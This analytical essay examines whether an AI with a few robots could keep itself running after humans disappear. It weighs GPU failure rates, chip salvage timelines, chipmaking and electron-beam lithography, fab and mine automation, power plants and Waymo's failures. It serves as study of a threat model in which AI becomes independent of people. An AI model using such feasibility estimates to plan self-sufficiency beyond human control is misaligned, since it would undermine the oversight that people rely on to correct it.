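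*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, gives a much higher failure rate for the same machine. It states that Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, and derives a rate of about 0.3 failures per GPU per year. This is hard to reconcile with the failure counts. At that rate, nearly 80% of the GPUs would have failed during their average service of a little over five years, but only about 22% did.

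Titan also supports Byrnes's point about careful cooling. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions were still working after six years. But many of the failures had an unexpected cause. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran Titan, GPUs began failing in 2016 because one small component on their circuit boards was corroding. An AI that relied on millions of chips of the same design could lose a large share of them to a single fault like this.

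Newer chips may be more fragile. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If every failure had permanently destroyed a chip, IBM would have lost 22–46% of its chips each year.

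Most faults are less serious than that. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer for up to two and a half years. Memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, and resetting the chip or restarting the computer around it could clear many faults. In one case this took 23 hours. In another, a memory fault lasted 17 days because no monitoring system had prompted anyone to reset the chip. An AI looking after its own hardware would need to watch for such faults, but it could clear many of them without a spare part. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that less than 1% of sealed servers on the sea floor failed in two years without repair.

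### How much time salvage could buy

To see what these rates mean for Byrnes's AI, suppose that the machines can reach 100 million usable chips and make no new ones, and that 5% of the remaining chips fail for good every year, whether running or in storage. The number left after *t* years is 100 million × 0.95ᵗ. Half are gone after about 13 and a half years, and about 4.6 million remain after 60 years.

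The AI would have those 60 years to start making new chips. That might be enough even if restarting the factories took decades, as Lee thinks it could. But Lee was imagining a world with billions of people at work and the rest of industry still running.

The result depends mostly on the failure rate:

| Assumed permanent losses | Chips left after 10 years | Time until 4.6 million are left |
|---|---|---|
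| 5% a year | 60 million | 60 years |
| 5% in the first year, rising by half a percentage point each year | 47 million | about 26 years |
| 30% a year, close to the rate in GATE | 2.8 million | about 9 years |
| 2% a month, the low end of IBM's hardware failures | 8.9 million | about 13 years |
| 5% a month, the high end | 0.2 million | 5 years |

The last three rows are probably too pessimistic, because they either use a failure rate that doesn't fit Titan's records or treat every hardware fault as a dead chip. The second row may be the most realistic for chips in constant use, since old equipment tends to fail more often than new. The machines could do better than that row by keeping most of their chips switched off in a cool, dry place until they were needed. They would have to collect the chips fairly soon, before water from leaking roofs and floods got into the houses and data centres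 where people had left them.

The usefulness of 4.6 million chips depends on how many it takes to run one AI. If one is enough, as Byrnes supposes, the chips could support a workforce about two-thirds as large as the 7 million digital workers Epoch AI thought OpenAI could deploy. If each robot needs 10,000 chips, the original 100 million could direct only 10,000 robots, and the remaining 4.6 million only 460. Today's leading models are too large for a single chip, so the commenter's doubts about computing power matter more to the outcome than the doubts about electricity.

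Batteries would also cause trouble before the chips ran out. A car battery left standing loses its charge and can be ruined within a year or so, and lithium batteries lose capacity as they age. The AI itself could run without batteries by working only in daylight, but a robot that has to search the next town for chips must carry its power with it. The drives that store the AI's program also eventually lose data, but the AI can easily protect the program by keeping many copies and replacing the damaged ones.

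An Earth that had become hostile to life could make all of this harder. Heat ages solar panels and chips faster, and smoke or dust in the sky would reduce the power from every panel at once. The machines might still survive, but they would have fewer years to learn to make chips.

### The two robots

Byrnes's scenario is weakest where it depends on the robots. A robot that can cook a meal can probably learn to collect graphics cards from the houses on a street and plug them in. Building another robot out of car parts is much harder, and the first two would be wearing out in the meantime. The new robot may be clumsier than the one that built it, and if it then builds another, the faults could accumulate until the robots can no longer do fine work.

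In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that grow by taking parts from their surroundings and from other robots. Each part is a 28-centimetre bar that can lengthen and shorten itself and has a magnet at each end that attaches to other bars. Six separate bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which combined and folded into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5% faster down a slope. In another test, a robot of this kind dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it found.

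This comes close to what Byrnes describes, but under much easier conditions. All the parts were identical and made for the purpose, and each had its own charged battery. A person at a keyboard steered them through every physical test, and the researchers added a ledge and an obstacle to help the robot fold itself up. Even so, a loose motor shaft could leave a triangle stuck. Wyder and colleagues write that most of today's robots have little ability to repair themselves, and think robots will have to be made of a few simple, interchangeable modules to maintain themselves this way. A robot made of salvaged car parts would have no such modules.

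Whether the robots multiply depends on how long they last and how much work it takes to build one. If a robot works for two years before it fails beyond repair, and building another takes one robot a year, each robot can leave two successors and their numbers grow. If building one takes three years of work, each robot leaves fewer than one successor on average and the population dies out, however many chips are still in storage. Finding parts, cleaning panels and repairing other robots also leaves less time for building.

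The greatest danger would come at the beginning. If each of the two robots had a 20% chance of breaking down for good before they finished the third, and the breakdowns were independent, the AI would have a 4% chance of losing both. The chance would be higher if a single flood or a shared fault could disable both. With a thousand robots from a factory or a warehouse, the AI could lose many and still continue, and it could assign some to repairs while the rest collected chips.

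## Making chips without people

Machines could use salvaged chips for a while, but they would eventually have to make new ones. Chipmaking is a hard test for a machine economy because it takes many steps, some of which very few firms perform. Chip factories are also among the most automated in the world, so it isn't obvious how much of the work people still do.

### From quartz to server

An AI processor starts as quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Electric furnaces heat the quartz with carbon to about 2,000 °C, and the carbon removes the oxygen. The remaining silicon is around 99% pure, which is far too impure for chips. Chemical plants turn it into a liquid, distil the liquid, and deposit the silicon on hot rods. It now contains no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. A machine melts this silicon in a quartz crucible and slowly draws out a single crystal as wide as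 a dinner plate. Wire saws cut the crystal into wafers less than a millimetre thick.

Sensors and software control much of the crystal-growing process, but people tend the furnaces, take out the finished rods, load the crucibles and repair the equipment. A crucible must be made of exceptionally pure quartz and usually lasts for only one crystal, so a wafer plant needs a constant supply.

The wafers go to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds up each chip in layers. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch company's annual report for 2025, describes the steps for one layer. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern into the resist with light, and other machines bake and develop it. Reactive gases etch away the material that the resist leaves exposed. The fab may then fire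 ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, before stripping off the resist and starting the next layer. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

ASML has about 83% of the world market for lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers use for the finest layers. An EUV machine costs about $180 million, and ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, of which ASML makes 15%, according to *Supply chain geometry*, an online chart that draws on ASML's filings. The company has 5,100 suppliers.

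The mirrors show why so few firms can make the parts. Winston, who writes the newsletter Frontier, explains that the light bounces off about eleven mirrors on its way to the wafer, and each reflects at most 70% of the light that hits it. Less than 2% of the light reaches the wafer (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02), and slightly worse mirrors would lose much of that. He reports that the hardest parts to make have exactly one qualified supplier each.

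Assembling the machines also takes a lot of skilled labour. The newest type arrives in 250 crates, and according to Intel, 250 engineers spend six months putting it together on site, which amounts to 125 person-years of work.

Machines that inherited the fabs would not need to build new lithography equipment straight away. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The machines might also manage without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Even a current 3-nanometre chip uses EUV for only a handful of layers, and older deep ultraviolet equipment prints the rest. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet alone. But Tom's Hardware reports that this can take 34 patterning steps where EUV needs nine, and each extra step adds a risk of ruining the wafer.

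A processor also needs memory. The fast memory in AI servers comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which run their own fabs. All three now also use EUV for their advanced memory chips (LaPedus, *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*). A packaging plant stacks the memory chips and joins them to the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI processors, says these plants use automatic transport, image recognition and machine learning, but also "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which people check or correct the software. Test machines then probe each chip's electrical contacts and separate out the defective chips. When a batch fails, engineers have to work out why. Finally, assembly workers fit the chips, cables and cooling into servers.

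TSMC employs 83,825 people, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, and ASML more than 44,000. Together they employ about 128,000 people, before counting the memory makers, the other toolmakers or ASML's suppliers. Many of these people design, sell or manage, and a machine economy that only copied existing chips could do without most of that work, but not without the people who keep the equipment running.

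### What the factories already do by themselves

People hardly touch the wafers in a leading fab. Carriers on overhead tracks take them from one machine to the next, and TSMC has extended this system to connect several of its largest fabs. Software also controls much of what happens to the wafers. Industry Asia Pacific reports that TSMC keeps results from drifting by using machine learning to process hundreds of thousands of parameters across thousands of manufacturing steps, and that it runs its scheduling on Nvidia's H200 processors. TSMC is also developing AI vision systems to look for defects, according to SemiWiki.

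Some of the people who supervise this work can be far from the plant. Zafar's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports an executive's account of how the company uses AI in manufacturing. An AI could take over the same remote connection and use it to steer the wafers and adjust the machines, but not to open a machine and replace a worn part.

Most of the remaining hands-on work is repair. A typical fab has hundreds of machines that need regular, complex maintenance, according to an announcement by the American toolmaker Lam Research, reported in Semiconductor Digest. TSMC still advertises for engineers to maintain the equipment on its production line, diagnose faults and fix them.

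Lam Research's robot Dextro began to take over a little of the maintenance work in chip fabs in late 2024. It is an arm on a mobile base with interchangeable tools for three jobs, including cleaning the chambers in which gases etch the wafers and replacing the parts that wear out there. *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that it fits such parts more than twice as accurately as a person working by hand. Several advanced fabs already had one when Lam announced it, and The Robot Report quotes a Samsung vice president who called its work a "milestone in Samsung's journey to the autonomous fab". But a human operator controls it (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*). Dextro shows that a robot arm can be precise enough for some fab maintenance, but not that a robot can find out for itself why a chamber is contaminated.

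AI also helps with diagnosis. Doh Seung-yong, who runs digital transformation at SK Hynix, said in March 2026 that AI had more than halved processing times in areas such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026) quotes him as saying that the system draws on engineers' judgement and expertise to "aid decision-making", so engineers still make the decisions.

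At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, SK Hynix announced a 2030 target for a fully autonomous fab, without saying where it would be. The company wants robots in "areas still highly dependent on humans", but the examples Doh gave were mostly about moving things: smarter overhead carriers, robots with cameras, and driverless carts that would help cut the stock of spare parts by about 30%. In June, *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* (Buntz, 2026) reported that a detailed simulation of the company's fabs was in place, with commercial use to follow in stages.

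Samsung's plan goes further on repair. At the same conference, it showed a video in which a mobile robot carries parts to a faulty machine, where a humanoid robot takes them and inspects the equipment. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) treats the video as a roadmap, not as footage of a working factory. Samsung says the software already exists. When a machine behaves oddly, a program alerts a set of AI agents, which diagnose the fault and start to respond. According to the company, this cuts the time to restore production to about a third. Samsung (2026) has also promised to turn all its manufacturing, not just chips, into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, from incoming materials to final shipment, though such factories could still have maintenance crews.

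Staff numbers don't yet suggest that fabs will soon run without people. TSMC's workforce was due to pass 100,000 by the end of 2026, because new plants were adding jobs faster than automation was reducing the need for workers in the old ones. A fall in the number of workers per wafer would be better evidence of progress towards self-sufficiency, but chipmakers don't routinely publish that figure.

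### If every chip worker vanished

Lee thinks restarting the fabs could take decades if every semiconductor worker vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained, because tacit knowledge, such as the right settings for one machine in Taiwan, would be lost. According to AI Impacts, engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

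TSMC's job advertisement is consistent with this. Its requirements include an engineering degree but no experience, which suggests that new recruits learn to work with the machines from colleagues, who are gone in Lee's scenario.

A small version of his experiment has already happened at ASML. The company introduced the PAS 5500 lithography machine in the early 1990s, and nearly all of them are still in use. About ten years ago ASML started a programme to keep them running until at least 2035. Some of the electronics were obsolete, suppliers were ending support, and experienced engineers were retiring and taking their knowledge with them. ASML has had to recover lost documentation, reverse engineer parts of its own machines, and redesign critical components and test them at length.

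This partly supports Lee, because a rich company lost some of its understanding of a product it had never stopped servicing. It also shows that people can recover such knowledge from the hardware. But they had working machines, suppliers they could call and, presumably, some of the original engineers, while an AI in Lee's scenario would have only the machines.

The first of Cotra's two replies is that companies would already have trained AIs to do the work, because automating what the worker in Taiwan does would be profitable. They would have used reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and learns from its successes.

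Lee wasn't sure about the profit from running fabs without people. He asked whether they would run much faster, and guessed that most routine tasks were already automated. In his view, fabs need people mainly because machines sometimes break and somebody with very specific knowledge has to fix them. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, pointed out that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home. Cotra added that the gain would come from building more fabs, since AI companies were already asking TSMC for more chips than it could make.

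Events since then favour Cotra on this point. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) reports that TSMC used to add five or six plants a year and still can't meet demand at its new, faster pace. TSMC is also short of fab workers. The Korea Times' *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030* (2026) reports that Doh gave a similar reason at the Nvidia conference for SK Hynix's autonomous fab. He said new fabs take a long time to build and bring up to speed, so the company also has to get more out of its existing ones. Lee eventually agreed that companies would push to automate the work.

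Lee's example may also be among the easier kinds of knowledge for an AI to acquire, because machine settings are numbers that the fab's computers already record along with the results. An AI with ten years of these records might know more about how a machine behaves than any single technician. Knowledge that never reaches a computer is harder to acquire, such as how a properly seated seal feels or the faint smell that makes a technician check a pump. Robots such as Dextro could start to collect that information, but only for the jobs they do.

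The incentive also weakens further up the supply chain. Collier asked who would bother to train an AI on each of the thousands of components that go into a fab, some of them made by small firms for a handful of customers. Cotra's answer was general-purpose robotics. She expects the automation of physical work to follow the same course as that of mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, then trained systems on a very broad range of tasks, and those systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

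Her second reply is that AIs may become so good at learning that they wouldn't need prior training in every job. Faced with an unfamiliar machine, they would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

How fast this could go depends on how soon an AI discovers its mistakes. If a fault in an early layer only showed up in the finished chip, each attempt could take six months. Correcting ten such faults one after another would take five years, and forty would take 20 years, however clever the AI was. It could shorten this by processing many wafers at once with different settings and inspecting them after each layer. ASML says one of its newer inspection machines can give engineers information up to a month and a half sooner than the electrical tests at the end. But where one fault hid another, the AI would still have to find them in order.

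The AI would also need materials to practise with. Resist keeps for only about a year even in cold storage, so the stock in an abandoned fab would spoil before the AI had completed many rounds of practice. It would then have to learn to make resist as well. When the power failed, dust and moisture would get into rooms that are normally cleaner than an operating theatre.

Cotra's first reply is therefore the better one, but it works only if the training happens while people are still at work. It answers Lee if the AIs have time to prepare and wait until they are ready, but not if they have to run the fabs without people tomorrow.

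### Could a simpler factory do the job?

Byrnes thinks his AI and its two robots wouldn't have to revive the existing supply chain. Companies designed that chain to make chips cheaply, and he expects one designed to be simple to look very different. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws the circuit directly on the resist with a beam of electrons. He says it has finer resolution than EUV and is "a zillion times easier to build", but is too slow for any company to use for mass production. An AI with no competitors could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of the machines.

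He is right about the resolution and the speed. Electron beams have been in use since the 1970s, and de Boer (2023), in *Multi e-beam direct write*, confirms that resolution never limited them. Commercial single-beam machines can draw features below 5 nanometres, compared with 13 for a standard EUV machine. They are also fairly easy to build for chipmaking equipment. Since at least 1990, laboratories have converted electron microscopes to draw lines about 20 nanometres wide, using accessories that cost less than $100,000. Byrnes's robots could find suitable microscopes in universities.

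An optical machine is fast because it prints a large pattern in one exposure, while an electron beam has to draw the pattern bit by bit. *MAPPER* (Stegemann, 2018), a presentation for the Dutch company Mapper, gives the output of a traditional single-beam system as fewer than 25 full wafers a month. ASML's current EUV machine prints 220 wafers an hour. If it ran nonstop for 30 days, it would print one layer on 158,400 wafers, so matching it would take more than 6,300 single-beam machines.

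Machines with many beams would reduce that number a great deal:

| Electron-beam machine | Wafers printed | Machines needed to match one EUV machine |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, one beam | under 25 a month | over 6,300 |
| Multibeam's MBX, if ten times as productive | under 250 a month | over 630 |
| Mapper, 65,000 beams, monthly figure | over 450 a month | at most 350 |
| Mapper, hourly figure | 1 an hour | 220 |
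| Mapper's plan in 2009 | 10 an hour | 22 |

The monthly comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of EUV machines over electron beams, because they assume that an EUV machine runs without stopping, which none does. Replacing one that ran two-thirds of the time would take only about 4,200 single-beam machines.

*Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (Wieland, Pradelles and colleagues, 2019) gives the hourly figure for Mapper and describes the machine the company installed at a French research institute. *Maskless electron beam lithography* (2009) gives the 2009 figure and sets out Mapper's plan to get ten wafers an hour from 13,000 beams, and a hundred by grouping ten machines, each taking up about a square metre. By 2018 the company had a machine with five times as many beams as planned but only about a tenth of the speed, and it went bankrupt at the end of that year. Investors'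 impatience may explain the bankruptcy, as Byrnes would expect, but it doesn't explain why a team of specialists missed its speed target so badly. A fast electron-beam machine is evidently much harder to build than a slow one.

The fast machines also give up the advantage in resolution. Mapper's printed lines 40 nanometres wide, and LaPedus reports that Multibeam, an American company, is selling its MBX for specialised work and not for leading processors or memory. Printing finer lines would slow the machines down further. Electrons arrive at random, so each feature needs a certain number of them to print reliably. A feature half as wide and half as long has a quarter of the area, so the beam must deliver four times as many electrons to each square millimetre, which takes four times as long at the same current. Printing at 13 nanometres instead of 40 would take about nine and a half times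 as long, so matching one EUV machine would take around 2,100 of Mapper's machines instead of 220.

The AI would only have to replace its own chips as they failed, so it wouldn't have to match a modern fab. Suppose it has a million chips as large as Nvidia's H100, and 5% of them fail each year. It would then need 50,000 new chips a year, or about 1,700 wafers if each wafer yields 30 working chips. Stegemann shows a 28-nanometre chip that takes about 50 patterned layers. At that number of layers, the wafers would need about 83,000 exposures a year, which about 280 single-beam machines or 16 of Mapper's could do.

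The new chips would be much less powerful than the old ones. Google's first AI chip, which TSMC made with 28-nanometre technology, could do 92 trillion simple operations a second. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion and is only two and a half times as large. To keep the same computing power, the AI would need about nine times as much silicon, which would take about 2,500 single-beam machines or 140 of Mapper's. If it had a hundred million H100s to maintain, it would need 250,000 single-beam machines or 14,000 of Mapper's. It could manage with fewer than the millions of machines Byrnes imagined, unless it were growing quickly.

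Two robots made from car parts couldn't maintain thousands of machines. If servicing each machine took one robot a day every month, 2,500 machines would keep more than 80 robots busy, and the robots would have to be able to repair vacuum pumps and electron sources.

The many-beam machines also depend on chips. Mapper switches its beams on and off with a chip full of tiny openings, which it bought from TSMC, where it was made with 65-nanometre technology. An AI that wanted to equip a fab with these machines would need a working fab to make that chip, although it could salvage some or first make them slowly on single-beam machines.

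Electron beams would help most with learning. An optical machine prints from a mask, a master pattern that another factory has to make, while an electron-beam machine takes the pattern straight from software. Stegemann says this allows a single layer to be changed within a day. An AI learning by trial and error could correct a design and print it again without waiting for a new mask.

Other equipment might be better for mass production. Canon sells a machine that stamps the pattern into the resist, for about $15–20 million. It uses 90% less power than an EUV machine and handles 80 to 100 wafers an hour, so three could match one EUV machine. No major chipmaker uses it to mass-produce processors, because it aligns the layers less accurately and a single speck of dust between stamp and wafer can ruin a chip. An AI might still use it if it could accept a high share of defective chips. Electron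 beams could make the stamps, much as they already make masks for today's fabs. The old optical machines that ASML is keeping in service would be even easier to use, since they are already in fabs and need only parts.

Electron beams replace one of the seven steps in making a layer and remove the need for masks, but the AI would still have to deposit and etch each film, implant the ions, purify the silicon, and produce the resist and the gases. Byrnes is probably right that a machine economy could make usable chips with far fewer than ASML's 5,100 suppliers. Nobody has worked out how few it would need, because a company that can buy the best equipment has no reason to find out.

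## Running power plants, mines and data centres without people

Machines that could make their own chips would still need electricity and metal to make them, and data centres to run them. Companies have spent decades taking people out of power stations and mines, partly to save wages and because some of the work is dangerous, so these industries show which jobs machines tend to take over early. Companies usually automate the operation of equipment long before its repair. Construction seems to come later still, although the evidence for that is weaker.

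### Power plants

Some power plants already have no staff on site. In *Manning Madness*, Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, gives the example of a 147-megawatt gas plant near Dayton, Ohio, that runs only when demand is high. Operators start and stop many such peaking plants remotely, sometimes several hundred times a year. Bigger gas plants have a few people on site. Devanney counts three on shift at an 800-megawatt gas plant, compared with 14 at a 450-megawatt coal plant, where the fuel-handling and pollution-control equipment needs much more maintenance.

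Jenson, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies*, a study for the US Department of Energy, estimated how many people work on site at a typical power plant. Per gigawatt of capacity, their estimates were 544 people at a nuclear plant, 143 at a coal plant, 47 at a wind farm, 42 at a gas plant, 30 at a hydroelectric dam and 24 at a solar farm. They had no staffing data for battery sites and entered zero, but noted that somebody probably monitors and services the batteries.

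These figures understate how many staff solar and wind need compared with nuclear, because a solar farm produces on average only 23% of its maximum output and a nuclear plant produces 93%. Per gigawatt of electricity actually generated, solar needs about 100 people on site and nuclear about 580, which reduces the difference from more than twentyfold to less than sixfold.

Besides the staff on site, power generation needs people to produce fuel and replace worn-out plants. Jenson and colleagues give separate figures for fuel, construction and equipment manufacturing, so we can estimate how many people it would take to maintain an average output of one gigawatt indefinitely. The table spreads the work of building each plant over its expected life, which ranges from 25 years for a wind farm to 60 for a reactor.

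| Type of plant | Running it | Producing fuel | Building and replacing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 70 | 380 | 170 | 620 |
| Solar | 100 | none | 630 | 740 |
| Wind | 140 | none | 650 | 790 |
| Nuclear | 580 | 110 | 390–530 | 1,090–1,230 |
| Coal | 340 | 550 | 1,120 | 2,000 |
| Hydroelectric | 90 | none | 2,170 | 2,260 |

(All figures are people per gigawatt of average output, rounded separately to the nearest ten.)

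A gas plant has the smallest staff and needs the least labour in total, but five times as many people work on its fuel supply as in the plant. An AI that took over the control room would still depend on the crews at the wells and along the pipelines. Solar and wind farms need no fuel, which would suit machines with few robots, but more than four-fifths of the work goes into building and replacing them, and for a dam the share is about 96%. Fully automating the operation of solar farms, wind farms and dams would therefore save only a small part of the labour.

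The construction figures are rougher than the staffing figures. Jenson and colleagues derived them from builders' spending and assumed that American factories make all the equipment, although the United States imported about 88% of its solar panels in 2022. The totals also leave out the builders' suppliers of materials such as cement and steel. For a 50-megawatt solar farm, they estimate 258 years of work by builders and equipment makers, and another 213 by their suppliers.

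OECD's *Measuring Employment Generated by the Nuclear Power Sector* gives a separate estimate for nuclear power that agrees closely. It puts the labour needed for a one-gigawatt reactor at about 1,200 people for ten years to build it and about 600 to run it for the next fifty. That is about 12,000 person-years to build the plant and 30,000 to operate it, so nuclear power, unlike the other technologies here, takes more labour to run than to build. Dismantling the reactor takes another 5,000 person-years and looking after its waste about 3,000, but machines that had no need to prevent contamination could skip much of both.

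Machines could probably also skip some of the work of running a nuclear plant. American nuclear plants employ from 0.38 people per megawatt, at four large sites in Illinois, to 1.2 at the small Ginna plant in New York, so physics alone doesn't determine the number of staff. Some of the staff guard the plant against intruders. Devanney quotes a proposed law that would require only the security normal at large chemical works and dams. In a world without people, machines would have no human intruders to guard against, but they would still have to refuel the reactor and service its pumps and valves.

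Like the small gas plants, most substations on the grid have no resident staff. Operators in distant control rooms open and close their switches, and crews visit to inspect or repair the equipment. Drones now photograph many power lines, and some utilities use robot arms for simple jobs on live wires, although a crew generally has to drive the arm to the site and set it up. After a storm, people still clear fallen trees, raise new poles and string the cable. A machine running the grid without these crews would lose lines one by one, even if it could detect every fault.

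### A mine in Western Australia

Mining equipment is harder to run without people than a power plant, because much of it moves and the ground changes every day. Rio Tinto began automating its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, in the late 2000s. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a 2024 visit to one of these mines, Greater Nammuldi, where more than 50 driverless trucks each haul up to 300 tonnes.

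The trucks follow set routes, using lasers and radar to detect obstacles. Before a car with a human driver can enter their zone, it must carry a high-accuracy GPS unit and log in to the system, and a controller must confirm by radio that it has appeared there. The system then draws a virtual bubble around the car, and any truck that comes too close slows or stops. If a rock falls off one truck, the next one stops safely in front of it, but a person has to move the rock. The BBC's reporter also saw rough ground stop a couple of trucks, and others have lost their grip on wet roads.

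Rio Tinto's truck controllers sit in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from the mines, and each supervises around 25 trucks. In 2024 the company had more than 360 driverless trucks (about 84% of the fleet) across its 17 mines in the Pilbara, so roughly 15 controllers on duty could supervise them all. Staff in the same building direct nearly 40 automated drills. In Rio Tinto's *Gamers become miners*, an operator there describes using something like a games controller to crush ore.

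Trains then carry the ore to the coast. Rio Tinto spent $940 million on automating a network with about 200 locomotives and more than 1,700 kilometres of track, according to its *World first autonomous trains deployed*. Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* explains that staff in Perth set the route, and computers on the train and in the control centre then drive it through as many as 42 public level crossings. The trains are 2.4 kilometres long and have covered about 4.5 million kilometres since 2019.

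Yet around 400 people are on site at Greater Nammuldi at any one time, flying in for four to eight days. If each of the 50 trucks still needed a driver on two shifts a day, there would be about 100 more, which suggests that driverless trucks have reduced the number of people at the mine by about a fifth. Rio Tinto says nobody lost their job. Some truck drivers became controllers, while others learned to operate excavators, loaders and bulldozers, which still had drivers. Komatsu and Caterpillar are developing driverless versions of these machines, and Rio Tinto is following that work closely.

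#### Who mends the trucks

Rio Tinto calls Gudai-Darri, an iron ore mine that opened in 2022, its most technologically advanced mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Rio Tinto's *Gudai-Darri* lists 26 driverless trucks, five automated drills, a robotic laboratory for testing ore, and water carts that detect dust and spray it automatically. A solar farm of 83,000 panels should supply about a third of the mine's electricity. But Rio Tinto's *Finding better ways to provide the materials the world needs* names maintenance as one of many jobs at Gudai-Darri that "we still need people to do on-site".

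In Mining Magazine's *Automation skills booster*, Jarvas Croome, chief executive of the equipment dealer WesTrac, said that the driverless trucks at Gudai-Darri would need the same maintenance skills as trucks with drivers, plus skills for an "additional automation layer". Mechanics now have to look after sensors, radios and computers as well as engines and tyres. Rio Tinto planned to keep sending employees to a training centre to learn these skills.

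At Gudai-Darri, the company has made one repair much easier by redesigning the reclaimer, a huge machine that scoops ore from a stockpile with buckets mounted on a wheel. Crews used to shut the machine down and remove worn components one at a time. Now they can replace the whole wheel. A robot could swap a wheel more easily than it could find and replace dozens of worn parts in place, although someone would then have to overhaul the old wheel in a workshop.

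An accident in May 2024 shows how a breakdown can bring people back into an automated system. Rio Tinto sent a train to recover an ore train that had broken down about 80 kilometres south of Karratha, and the recovery train ran into it. QMEB's *Two driverless heavy vehicles crash within weeks* reports that, according to the union, five maintenance workers had to get clear before the impact. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* reports that the company suspended a procedure called "on-site override" while it investigated, and that the union claimed somebody had sent the override command to the wrong train. Rio Tinto maintained that its signalling and driving software were safe. If the union was right, the fault lay in the handover between the software and the people doing the repair, and machines that did their own repairs would also have to identify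 the right train.

Driverless haulage has since spread much further. The BBC cites a count of more than 2,000 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2024, about four times as many as in 2020. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 trucks at another Pilbara mine, Roy Hill, have now moved more than 500 million tonnes. The Roy Hill trucks are conversions, so existing mines can also do without drivers. But this growth is in automated hauling, and it is little evidence of whether repair can be automated too.

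A human-level AI could plausibly do most of the work in the Perth control room already, because that work consists of watching screens and sending commands. It would need robots to do the work of the 400 people at the mine. It would also need to keep the GPS satellites useful, since they rely on regular corrections from ground stations that people run.

### Waymo and rare situations

A mining company can fence off its trucks and control which vehicles come near them, but Waymo's driverless taxis have to handle whatever happens on public roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions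 that the cars and their software changed during that period, so the results may not apply to the present fleet. Even so, the record is long enough that ordinary city driving no longer looks like the main difficulty in running vehicles without people.

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. After its cars drove into construction zones there in May 2026, the company paused freeway rides across the country, changed the software and gradually brought the service back from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes a video from the next day in which a Waymo car tries to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

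On 11 November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company again stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

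After millions of uneventful trips, the cars still could not handle a closed lane reliably, and the software repairs made after May did not solve the problem. Three cars made the same error in the same place. Cars with identical software can all make the same mistake, which human drivers rarely do. But a correction that works reaches every car at once.

The driverless cars failed at a road under repair, which matters for machines that have to maintain themselves because maintenance consists largely of unusual situations. Equipment that behaves as expected doesn't need mending. Without people, a driverless truck couldn't endanger road workers, but nobody would put cones or warning signs in front of a bridge damaged by flooding. The machines would have to recognise the damage themselves, and some would be lost in the process.

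A human-level machine wouldn't necessarily have Waymo's difficulties. A machine with the judgement of an ordinary driver would understand what a row of cones means. Waymo also keeps remote staff who help cars that get into trouble, which is why Reimer says of its service, "It is not autonomous driving". Like the controllers in Perth, those staff do a job that needs no body, and a sufficiently capable AI could replace them. But Waymo's record shows that a very good average doesn't establish whether a system can cope alone, because people may be handling the cases that would otherwise stop it.

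### Data centres

The machines in a data centre mainly do computation, so routine operation requires almost no manual work. Software assigns jobs to servers, moves jobs off faulty servers, adjusts the cooling and restarts chips that have stopped responding. Technicians replace hardware that a restart can't fix.

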